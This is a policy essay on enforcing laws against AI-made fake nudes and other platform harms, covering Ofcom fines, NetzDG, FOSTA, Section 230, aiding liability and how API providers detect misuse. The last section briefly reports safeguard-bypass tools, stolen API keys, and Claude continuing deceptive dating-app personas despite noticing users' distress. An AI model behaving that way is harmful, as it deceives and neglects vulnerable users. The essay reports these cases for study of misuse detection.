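The UK has the most detailed public record of enforcement. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) reports 31 fines on 11 providers by October 6, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of the firms in Ofcom's early cases are small and based overseas. Some are incorporated in countries where company registers require little information, and a foreign court may not recognise a British judgment.

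So lawmakers who regulate platforms because users are hard to reach may find that the platforms are hard to reach too. A platform is a better target than its users only if it has assets or a business that the regulator can reach. In serious cases, the Act lets a court order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or order internet providers to block it. But Ofcom cannot seek such an order merely because a site has not paid. Griffiths suggests allowing orders in that case, and also against sites that have blocked British users but could easily let them back in.

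Enforcement aims to change what a site does, so it can succeed even when a fine goes unpaid. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a request for information, and the site introduced checks. Even if the provider never paid, the checks would protect children better than a paid fine with no change to the site.

The case against X is slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on January 12, after reports that people were using Grok to make and share sexual images. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, but it had still made no findings on whether X's handling of fake nudes broke the law. Ofcom also discovered that users who had not proved their age could see some pornography behind age gates. This flaw was not directly connected with the Grok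 reports, and X fixed it at once.

### Did people come to less harm?

In October, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, gave MPs X as an early example of changed behaviour (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). Changes like the age-gate repair are real, but they measure what firms do, and the evidence on harm is less encouraging. In November, the chair of a House of Lords committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript).

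That finding is limited evidence for or against the Act. Nine months is a short time for large firms to rebuild their systems, and exposure might have risen without it. A comparison over time within one country can't separate the law's effect from everything else that changed. The finding is also about what children see, so we can learn little from it about how many people make fake nudes of adults.

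Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied fully from January 2018 until the Digital Services Act largely replaced it in 2024. Social networks with more than two million German users had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. Networks could be fined up to €50 million for a faulty complaints system, but not for a single wrong decision.

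In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2022), Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz examined whether the law reduced attacks on refugees. They compared towns where many people followed the far-right AfD party on Facebook with towns where few did, before and after the law. Hate crimes against refugees fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of additional far-right Facebook use. Posts about refugees also became less inflammatory. This is rare evidence that a removal law reduced harm to people outside the platform, though the effect is small. Attacks had already been falling since 2016, and a steeper fall in the towns that started with the most attacks could produce a similar pattern.

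The platforms' own reports from Germany show that in the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items people reported under the law, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. The platforms did not delete everything on request, but the figures do not show how many of their decisions were right. A firm under a notice-based duty can also reduce its work by making notices harder to send. Facebook had received only 1,704 complaints, against more than 200,000 each for the other two, and critics blamed a form that was hard to find. In 2019 Germany fined Facebook €2 million for undercounting complaints.

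The American law FOSTA is the main warning about displacement. It took effect in April 2018, made it a crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and removed part of platforms' Section 230 immunity in cases of sex trafficking. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its whole personals section before the president had signed the bill, removing many lawful advertisements along with the unlawful ones.

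The GAO found in 2021 that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offense only once by that March, and that no court had awarded damages under the new civil provision. The market for sexual advertisements had split among many sites, some of which had moved abroad, and investigators found evidence and tips harder to obtain. But authorities had seized Backpage, the dominant site, under older laws five days before FOSTA was signed, so no one can separate the effects of the seizure from those of the law.

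*Erased* (2020), by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, surveyed sex workers about the same period. Of the 98 who answered online, almost three quarters reported less stable incomes and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers and there was no comparison group, so these percentages cannot be generalized to all sex workers. However, the survey identifies harms that a count of closed websites would miss.

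Deepfake sites could move abroad as readily as sexual advertisements did. But deepfake sites have no lawful users who depend on them for safety, so scattering the trade across less convenient sites would do less incidental damage than it did under FOSTA. The loss of evidence would matter just as much.

### The risk of removing too much

A platform that earns almost nothing from each post has little reason to keep one up after a removal request. Suppose a picture earns it one cent, the penalty for ignoring a valid request is $50,000, and the regulator catches one such failure in 1,000. Ignoring a valid request then costs the platform $50 on average. The platform is better off removing the picture whenever the chance that the request is valid exceeds 1 in 5,000, even before counting the cost of paying someone to review it. The Take It Down Act strengthens this incentive by protecting platforms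 that remove lawful material in good faith, and it does not require them to offer an appeal.

The best data on how often notices are faulty come from copyright law. Since 1998, American platforms have had a safe harbour from copyright claims over users' uploads if they respond to owners' notices and meet certain other conditions. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material plainly did not match the work that the sender claimed to own, equivalent to about 4.5 million requests in the full set. In total, 28.4% of the sample had some feature that raised clear questions about the requests' validity.

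Those errors in notices cause over-removal only when the platform complies, and the sample has no data on compliance. Most of the requests also came from automated systems that copyright owners or their agents used to search for copies. A woman reporting a fake nude of herself knows whether she posed for it, so her reports should be accurate more often. Some people will still misuse the system, for instance to take down an adult performer's lawful pictures or an embarrassing news photograph.

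Appeals are the oldest remedy. American copyright law lets a user send a counter-notice, and the platform can then restore the material unless the copyright owner sues. Urban and colleagues found that users rarely send one. The user has to give a name and address, accept a court's jurisdiction and make a statement under penalty of perjury, which is a lot to ask of someone who posted a short video. An appeal also helps only users who learn of the removal. The Digital Services Act therefore requires platforms to give users reasons, handle complaints free of charge and take part in disputes before independent bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

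Penalties for false notices have been less effective. American copyright law makes a sender liable for knowingly misrepresenting that material is infringing, but courts have required proof that the sender did not honestly believe the claim. A careless sender can therefore escape liability, and the test is hard to apply to notices sent by software, which has no beliefs. The European rule avoids this problem by requiring platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from people who often send obviously unfounded ones. That works against bulk senders but not against a person who sends one false report about an enemy.

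A third approach is to judge the platform's system rather than each decision, so that it does not risk a fine every time it leaves a doubtful post up. Even the British 48-hour rule works this way. DSIT's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a government memorandum on human rights, describes it as a duty to have "proportionate systems and processes", so missing one deadline is not automatically a breach. This should worry platforms less than a penalty for each picture would, but it also gives the colleague a weaker right to have her picture removed on time.

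Systemic duties can still cause firms to restrict lawful material. Irandoost and Parry, in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, recount examples that BBC Verify found after the Act's duties to protect children began in Britain. X restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for relatives, although it showed no bodies. It also restricted footage of a parliamentary speech that remained available on Parliament's website. X lifted the restriction on the Gaza video after the BBC contacted it. The Act requires complaint procedures and particular regard for free expression, but few users can get a broadcaster to complain for them. These examples show that over-restriction happens, but not how often.

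How much over-removal to accept depends on what the rule covers. Wrongly removing a video about a war can deprive thousands of people of information. Wrongly removing an image reported as a fake nude usually affects fewer people, and leaving an actual fake nude up for another week can do lasting damage. That favours a short deadline for intimate images, with platforms hiding the picture first and letting the poster appeal afterwards. The same deadline would be a poor choice for disputed political claims.

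### What Meta's $17 billion bought

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 American states that it had designed its platforms to addict children and had hidden the risks. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the deal came in the second week of a trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* gives the amount as "up to" $17.1 billion.

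The payment is more than a thousand times the total of Ofcom's fines but only about one month of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025. A fine under the British Act could in principle be of similar size, since 10% of Meta's revenue would be about $20 billion if all of it qualified.

Jenna Sherman, who campaigns against nudify apps, argues in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) that the sum demonstrates how much pressure state attorneys general can exert. But Florida's attorney general called the settlement a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*). The amount alone does not show which view is right. Meta cannot recover the money by changing its conduct, so the payment's effect on what it does next depends on whether it expects to pay again.

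The commitments in Meta's proposed settlement are better evidence of what might change than the payment is. Meta would put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop sending them push notifications during weekday school hours, check ages more robustly and limit features such as "like" counts. Because these are changes to Meta's own product, the case is a closer precedent for suing the maker of an image generator over its design than for holding a payment firm or model host responsible for what its customers do.

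Six weeks after the deal, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of a new feature, Instagram Instants, before launching it. The investigation is not a finding of fault, and the American settlement does not bind Meta in the UK. But if Meta had changed how it develops products everywhere, it should be able to produce the risk assessment for Instants. In the United States, researchers outside Meta could test some of the settlement's promises by registering accounts as 14-year-olds and recording whether notifications arrive on a school morning.

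## Immunity, knowledge and free speech in United States law

If the colleague with the altered photograph sues the API provider in an American court, Section 230 may block her claim. If it doesn't, she may have to prove that the provider knew of the wrong and helped bring it about. The provider can also argue that the First Amendment protects what its model produces.

### Whose content an AI output is

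Section 230 protects an online service from being treated as the publisher only of information "provided by another information content provider", a phrase Reason magazine quotes in discussing chatbots. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore both be content providers for the same picture, and a firm that helped make it loses the protection.

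App stores have a fairly simple defence. The operator of a nudify app supplies its code and description, so anyone who claims that Apple should never have listed the app is blaming Apple for publishing someone else's material. An API provider has a weaker defence because its own model generates the output.

The provider can reply that its model is a neutral tool, and that the man supplied the photograph and the instruction. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ask whether a service contributed to what makes the material unlawful. The man uploaded a picture of a clothed woman, and the model added the nudity. The provider therefore contributed the unlawful part under that test, even though the man asked for it.

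Trial courts have begun to distinguish AI that handles other people's content from AI that writes it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal court in California let X keep its immunity although it used generative AI to moderate posts. In March 2026, the same district court ruled on two lawsuits over Facebook advertisements for a scam involving Chinese penny stocks. It rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in *Bouck v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had contributed to the wording of the advertisements, but accepted it in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained about the algorithm that spread them. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that the *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost a few months later, because federal securities law displaced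 their claims.

*Bouck* could also help plaintiffs with the second barrier, proving knowledge. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain that in false advertising cases, someone who sues a platform for helping an advertiser must show that the platform knew its tool was being misused. If the platform counts as the creator of the advertisement, showing that it provided the tool may be enough. But the *Bouck* court only assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and nobody has established how much of the advertisements Meta's AI wrote.

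Some AI companies may doubt that Section 230 covers them. Character.AI, which runs a chatbot app, did not use it as a defence when a mother sued over her son's suicide. An observer quoted in Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that the defence probably doesn't work for chatbots.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal by Meta in a case brought by California, holding that a company has no automatic right to appeal as soon as a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence (Nguyen, 2026, in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). Unless it gets permission to appeal, the company must keep defending the case, which gives it more reason to settle.

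### Commissions and payments

Some plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over payments instead of content. Users of casino-style phone apps sued Apple, Google and Meta, alleging that the games break state gambling laws. The companies process payments for the games' virtual chips and take a commission.

Judge Edward Davila, who is hearing the case in California, first held that Section 230 protected the companies when they promoted the apps and helped app makers attract players, but not when they processed payments, according to SIIA, a software industry association. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back without deciding who was right and told Davila to consider each of more than 120 claims separately, according to MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps*.

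In 2025 Davila dismissed some of the state-law claims but let the core of the case continue. According to TechDigest, he described the plaintiffs' theory as a claim that the companies "improperly processed payments for social casino apps". He also allowed an immediate appeal, and the Ninth Circuit was still receiving briefs in July 2026.

Apple (2026) argues on appeal that a duty to refuse these payments amounts to a duty not to distribute particular content for money, and that a newspaper is still a publisher when it charges for copies. Google (2026) makes a similar argument, adding that its payment system is a neutral tool and that a ruling against it would threaten publishers with sweeping liability. The plaintiffs, supported by the privacy group EPIC, reply that they are suing the companies for selling and profiting from illegal products, not for publishing anyone's speech.

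Apple could obey a ban on these payments by refusing to sell the chips, without removing any apps, which favours the plaintiffs. But Apple would have to examine what each app sells to know which payments to refuse, and reviewing other people's material is a publisher's role.

The payment argument is strongest when the sale itself is the offence, as the plaintiffs say it is under gambling law. The harm from a nudify app comes from the picture it produces, so unless a statute forbids taking money for such an app, a complaint about Apple's commission is hard to separate from one about the app's content. A victory for the casino plaintiffs would therefore help the colleague less than it might seem.

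### What a supplier has to know

A supplier can be liable for *aiding and abetting* if it knowingly gives substantial help to someone else's wrongful act. Three recent Supreme Court rulings, all unanimous in their result, make that hard to prove against an ordinary business.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack by an Islamic State (ISIS) gunman on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms and did too little to stop it. The Court ruled for the companies, finding that ISIS had used the platforms "just like everyone else", that the relatives had not tied the companies' help to the attack, and that failing to remove users was mostly inaction. The relatives also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, but not how much, and the Court noted that it could have been as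 little as $50. The Court said a supplier might still be liable in other cases, such as when it provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous.

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached criminals in Mexico. A federal statute bars most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, with an exception for companies that aid a violation of gun law. Mexico alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew to be selling to traffickers. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Kagan wrote that this allegation did not meet the exception, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with. A company that knows some people misuse its products doesn't become their accomplice by failing to police them, even if it could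 do more to prevent the crimes. Earning money from ordinary gun sales did not make the manufacturers participants.

The API provider's position is closest to that of Cox, an internet provider. Music companies told Cox which accounts were repeatedly downloading pirated songs, and Cox kept many of them connected. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that liability for contributing to copyright infringement requires intent, which continuing to serve a known infringer does not prove. A plaintiff can show intent only if the firm encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

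Copyright law also imposes *vicarious liability* on firms that profit directly from infringement and have the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The appeals court had rejected this claim because Cox's customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision.

Now suppose the colleague's lawyer sends the API provider the app operator's name and several examples of fake nudes. The provider does not reply and continues to serve the operator on its usual terms.

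| Ruling | What helps the colleague | What helps the provider |
|---|---|---|
| *Taamneh* | The provider knows about one named customer, and its own model makes each picture | The operator gets the same service as every other customer |
| *Smith & Wesson* | She can identify the customer and the pictures, as Mexico could not do with illegal sales | Indifference to a customer's conduct is not participation in it |
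| *Cox* | The provider may charge for each picture, so it profits more directly than Cox did | Warnings and continued service do not prove intent |

The warning alone would probably not be enough for an aiding claim. Her case would be much stronger if the provider had given this operator help it does not give others, such as switching off a filter or training a special model. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully use. The government had warned the company that convicted doctors were buying from it, but it kept promoting bulk sales with discounts.

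*Cox* applies only to copyright, but the colleague may have a copyright claim. If she took the photograph herself, she normally owns the copyright and could argue that the altered version infringes it. Section 230 does not bar federal copyright claims. *Cox* would still defeat a claim that the provider contributed to the infringement, unless the provider had tailored its service to infringement. A vicarious liability claim looks more promising, because an API provider often charges by use and can refuse any request.

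An aiding claim requires that the supplier actually knew of the wrong, whereas under dram-shop law it is enough that a server should have known a customer was drunk. Federal courts have rejected claims against banks that merely ignored suspicious activity in a customer's account. An API provider that never examines its customers' requests may therefore be safer from liability than one that does, much as Indiana's law favours bartenders who avoid looking.

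### Google as a supplier to Character.AI

A federal court in Florida applied these ideas to an AI supplier in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI. Google did not run the app, but it had previously employed the company's two founders and supplied the company with computing power. In August 2024, Google agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired the founders.

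Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI, and Google asked the court to dismiss the claims. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The judge let three theories about Google's role as a supplier proceed.

The first treated Google as the maker of a component. A component maker can be liable for a defective product if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product and this caused the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. It would not have been enough for Character.AI to use technology that Google had made public.

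On the aiding claim, the judge found that the complaint sufficiently alleged actual knowledge by citing Google's internal reports on the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier Google model on which Character.AI's model was allegedly based. Google argued that it had given no substantial assistance. The judge distinguished *Taamneh* because anyone could use Twitter, whereas Google had allegedly adapted its cloud services to one sophisticated customer.

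Garcia also claimed *unjust enrichment*, which lets a plaintiff recover a benefit that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep. The judge held that Google's indirect benefit from a model trained on users' data did not support the claim, but that access to Sewell's own data could. A similar claim would be hard for the colleague to make, because the app operator, not the colleague, pays the API provider's fee.

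Both findings on aiding are open to challenge. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge could not yet consider whether Google or Character.AI had fixed the problems in those reports. Two technology industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported Google's request for an immediate appeal, arguing that *Taamneh* rules out liability for providing cloud services. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the lawsuit.

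*Garcia* is therefore a useful precedent against a supplier that works closely with one customer, but much less so against an API provider whose customers sign up online and all get the same model. Its reasoning on negligence may apply more widely. The judge held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control, and a negligence claim doesn't require proof that the firm actually knew of a wrong. However, the risk in *Garcia* came from the app's design, and another court might hesitate to extend the duty to a sound model that a customer misuses.

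### Is AI output speech?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to penalise speech, including through damages awarded by a court. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that Character.AI's users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining why a model's words express anything. The judge also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which she asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves its moderation decisions to an AI.

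The settlement left that question open, and courts had still not definitively answered it by July 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence. She claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband.

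A ruling on social media feeds is less favourable to technology companies. In August 2026 a federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The ruling does not settle whether text generated by a model is protected speech, because a feed selects posts that people have already written.

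Mark Lemley, Peter Henderson and Eugene Volokh argue that the First Amendment should protect AI output, mainly because of users' rights. The introduction to their article appears in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* on The Volokh Conspiracy. The argument is persuasive for text that people ask to read. A government that banned chatbots from criticising it would restrict what citizens can learn, whether or not a program can mean anything by its words.

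Even if the First Amendment protected AI output, some lawsuits could still succeed. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes that the amendment does not protect defamation, incitement, true threats or obscenity. Under existing doctrine, it does protect computer-generated sexual images of children that are not obscene. The Supreme Court established that rule in 2002 but did not decide whether the amendment protects images made by altering photographs of real children, the kind the Tennessee teenagers complain about.

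A plaintiff may still need to prove fault, which is hard when no person chose the words. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over its AI's output. He alleges that the company deliberately built a bias against him into the model, an allegation he says he got from the chatbot itself. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 the judge declined to rule out the allegation so early in the case.

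A ban on a tool for making fake nudes is easier to attack than a ban on making a nude of a real person without consent, because the same tool can alter pictures of people who have agreed or who do not exist. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Techdirt condemns both nudify apps and Grok, but it still called the ban "ridiculously overbroad". In 2020 Minnesota's supreme court upheld a narrower law against sharing private sexual images without the consent of the person shown.

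### What a statute can change

State courts can create new duties without waiting for a legislature, as several did for bars in the 1970s. But neither state courts nor state legislatures can set aside Section 230, which overrides conflicting state law. Congress can, and it removed part of the immunity when it passed FOSTA. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2023 would have excluded generative AI from Section 230.

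A statute can also change what a victim has to prove. In *Cox*, the Supreme Court was reluctant to extend liability for other people's infringement beyond its precedents when Congress had not provided for it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could define how much knowledge or help is enough for copyright liability. A legislature could do the same for harm done with AI, for example by presuming that a firm knows about a customer's conduct once it has been warned, as California's AB 621 does for some suppliers of deepfake pornography services. It could also create a duty that does not depend on aiding anyone. The Take It Down Act's removal duty applies even if the platform never intended to help the person who posted the picture.

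Courts generally act after an injury and decide the dispute in front of them. A judge in the colleague's case could award damages and perhaps order the provider to stop serving the operator. Only a legislature could require every image-editing app to disclose its model supplier or give a regulator the staff to test API providers.

Neither a legislature nor a lower court can override the First Amendment. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Court reasoned that a bookseller facing this penalty would sell only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books he had not. That was a criminal case, but an API provider could raise the same objection to a law that made it pay for every unlawful output, however carefully it had screened.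 A duty that begins when the provider receives credible evidence about a named customer would be easier to defend.

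## What API providers can see and stop

A duty that begins with credible evidence about a customer achieves little if the provider never gets any. API providers should have plenty, because every request passes through their computers, but they usually don't see what customers do with the answers.

### From a request to a suspension

Suppose the API provider behind the face-swap app takes misuse seriously. It would have six chances to notice or stop what the man is doing to his colleague's photograph:

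1. **Account and payment data.** The app's operator opened an account with a name, an email address and a payment card. The provider also logs the time and internet address of each request.
2. **Prompt.** The app sends the photograph with an instruction to alter it.
3. **Output.** The model makes a picture, which the provider can inspect before sending it back.
4. **Automated classifier.** A program trained to recognise forbidden material scores the prompt, the output or both. If the score is high enough, the provider refuses the request.
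5. **Human review.** An employee looks at the flagged request, and perhaps at the account's other requests.
6. **Suspension.** The provider closes the operator's account.

In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), Javadi, Cloete and colleagues worked out what a provider could learn from such records. Providers already keep some of them because they charge by use. Billing data would be enough to reveal a sudden jump in a customer's use of face recognition, but a provider would have to examine the content to detect repeated searches for one person's face. Javadi and colleagues treated these signs as reasons to look closer, not as proof of misuse.

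Suspension has been the usual sanction. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms of use. Microsoft has since sued people who broke into AI services. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four developers of tools for bypassing safeguards, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Their network used login details that customers had exposed online. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Microsoft withheld the names of two U.S. members to protect criminal investigations.

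### What a provider loses sight of

When a company builds an app on the provider's model, the provider knows the company's account but not the person using the app, and it has to rely on the company's own description of what the app does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extreme case. A studio in China used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these invented people talked to at least 25,000 real users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic concluded that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange".

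A reseller hides even more, because a single account can serve many customers. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The provider can ban such an account, but it then cuts off every customer behind the account without learning who they were. Lawful resale through a cloud company raises the separate question of who does the checking. Anthropic (2026) describes searching uploads for child sexual abuse images on its "first-party services", meaning those it runs itself. If another company sells access to the same model, a law would have to specify which company must search.

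Some business clients have agreements under which nobody keeps their requests. An automated classifier can still check each request as it passes, but investigators who become suspicious later have no past requests to review. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such agreements, but a platform for life scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve used one to hide what its users were asking.

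Account data can also point to the wrong person. Providers identify customers by a secret code called an API key, and criminals steal these keys. One hacker used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, so the requests seemed to come from the keys' rightful owners.

### Which harms show, and when

An API provider can detect some harms from a single request, others from a pattern of activity across an account, and a few only after the output has left the service.

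| Harm | Where it usually first shows | What the provider still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | A single request, if it asks for nudity | Whether the person shown agreed |
| Self-harm | A single conversation, if the user mentions it | What the user does next |
| Biological misuse | A single request, for known dangers; otherwise the customer's wider work | The purpose of research with two possible uses |
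| Cyber intrusion | A pattern across an account | Whether the target gave permission |
| Fraud | A pattern across an account, or a victim's complaint | How much money people lost |
| Persuasion | After publication | Who posts the material and whether it changes minds |

**Sexual images** are the easiest to catch. A provider can compare uploads with fingerprints of known child abuse images and use classifiers to look for new ones. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the second half of 2025.

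**Self-harm** is often visible to providers because users talk about it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes classifiers and prepared responses for suicidal thoughts in its consumer products. But recognising distress does not guarantee a good response. In a few of the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied as the invented person.

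Anthropic's classifier for **biological misuse** blocked requests for help with a grant application for work to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, although Claude later helped edit the project's research documents. The classifier let through most of the work in two projects on toxins that might become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and says that no classifier can reliably detect an expert's intent. When the company checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

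**Cyber intrusion** often looks like ordinary office work to an API provider. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. The volume of prompts can expose them, as when one group sent thousands of repetitive prompts about known software flaws and ways to exploit them. But a security company might send similar prompts while testing a client's network, and the prompts would not include the contract for that work. Users can also spread harmful work across accounts or providers, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of cases that involved several companies' models.

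**Fraud** is rarely visible in a single message. As Henderson and Lemley point out, an email written to steal a password can look identical to an honest one. A provider may learn far more from the whole account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose workers used ChatGPT to draft daily reports on how much to take from each victim. Some gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

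**Persuasion** is the hardest to judge from inside the service. OpenAI found that some posts from a Russian-linked operation received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, mainly because of who posted them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes prompts indicating that the users were probably working from China, though an honest campaign could have sent many of the same prompts. To find out whether the posts had attracted attention, OpenAI's investigators had to look at X, where most had little or no engagement.

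A duty to refuse requests therefore suits undressing tools and known biological dangers. A provider would need to monitor accounts over time to detect fraud and intrusion, and it will usually depend on outside reports to detect persuasion.

### Why an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people

Even an accurate detector can flag far more innocent accounts than dangerous ones if dangerous accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 100 are dangerous, and its detector catches 99% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would find 99 dangerous accounts but also flag about 100,000 innocent ones, roughly a thousand for each dangerous account found. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours.

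The general formula for the share of flagged accounts that are really dangerous is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Here π is the share of all accounts that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When π is tiny, false alarms outnumber correct detections even if f is small. With these numbers the share is about 0.1%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Dangerous accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Hours of review |
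|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 99 | About 100,000 | About 8,340 |
| False alarms fall to 0.001% | 99 | About 1,000 | About 92 |
| Only 100,000 accounts can use the risky feature, including all 100 dangerous ones | 99 | About 100 | About 17 |
| 100,000 accounts are dangerous instead of 100 | 99,000 | About 99,900 | About 16,600 |

A large company could staff 8,340 hours of review, which is the yearly work of four or five people. Repeating the review every week, with a new set of false alarms each time, would be harder. Five minutes is also an optimistic estimate. It may be enough to recognise a nudify app, but one of Anthropic's biology cases involved thousands of messages over several weeks.

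The last row shows why common abuse is easier to police than rare, catastrophic misuse. If one account in a thousand is abusive, about half of the flagged accounts are abusive, and a provider could reasonably limit them all while it checks. In the original example, automatic suspension would shut out 100,000 innocent customers to stop 99 dangerous ones. That might be justified to stop a weapon that could kill thousands, but not to stop most other harms.

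Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how often it bans accounts by mistake. In the second half of 2025 it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. At a minimum, about one ban in 850 was wrong by the company's own judgement. If the people who did not appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total would be about 47,000. The true number is probably lower, since people who run large numbers of fake accounts have little reason to appeal, but it could be higher if the company wrongly rejected many appeals.

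### What the providers have caught

The providers' published totals measure different things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports over 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, and a network can contain many accounts. Anthropic examined 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out those with too little detail to study. Neither figure provides a rate of misuse, and individual cases are more informative.

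| Case | What led to it | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: scam network in Cambodia | A lead from WhatsApp | Contact with perhaps hundreds of targets, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars |
| Anthropic: fake grassroots posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Posts published in batches of 50, with no sign that they reached real readers |
| Anthropic: missile engineers in Yemen | An internal investigation | A test firing of a guided rocket, which seems to have failed |
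| Anthropic: platform for virus researchers | A classifier that blocked a request | Dozens of researchers already had access |
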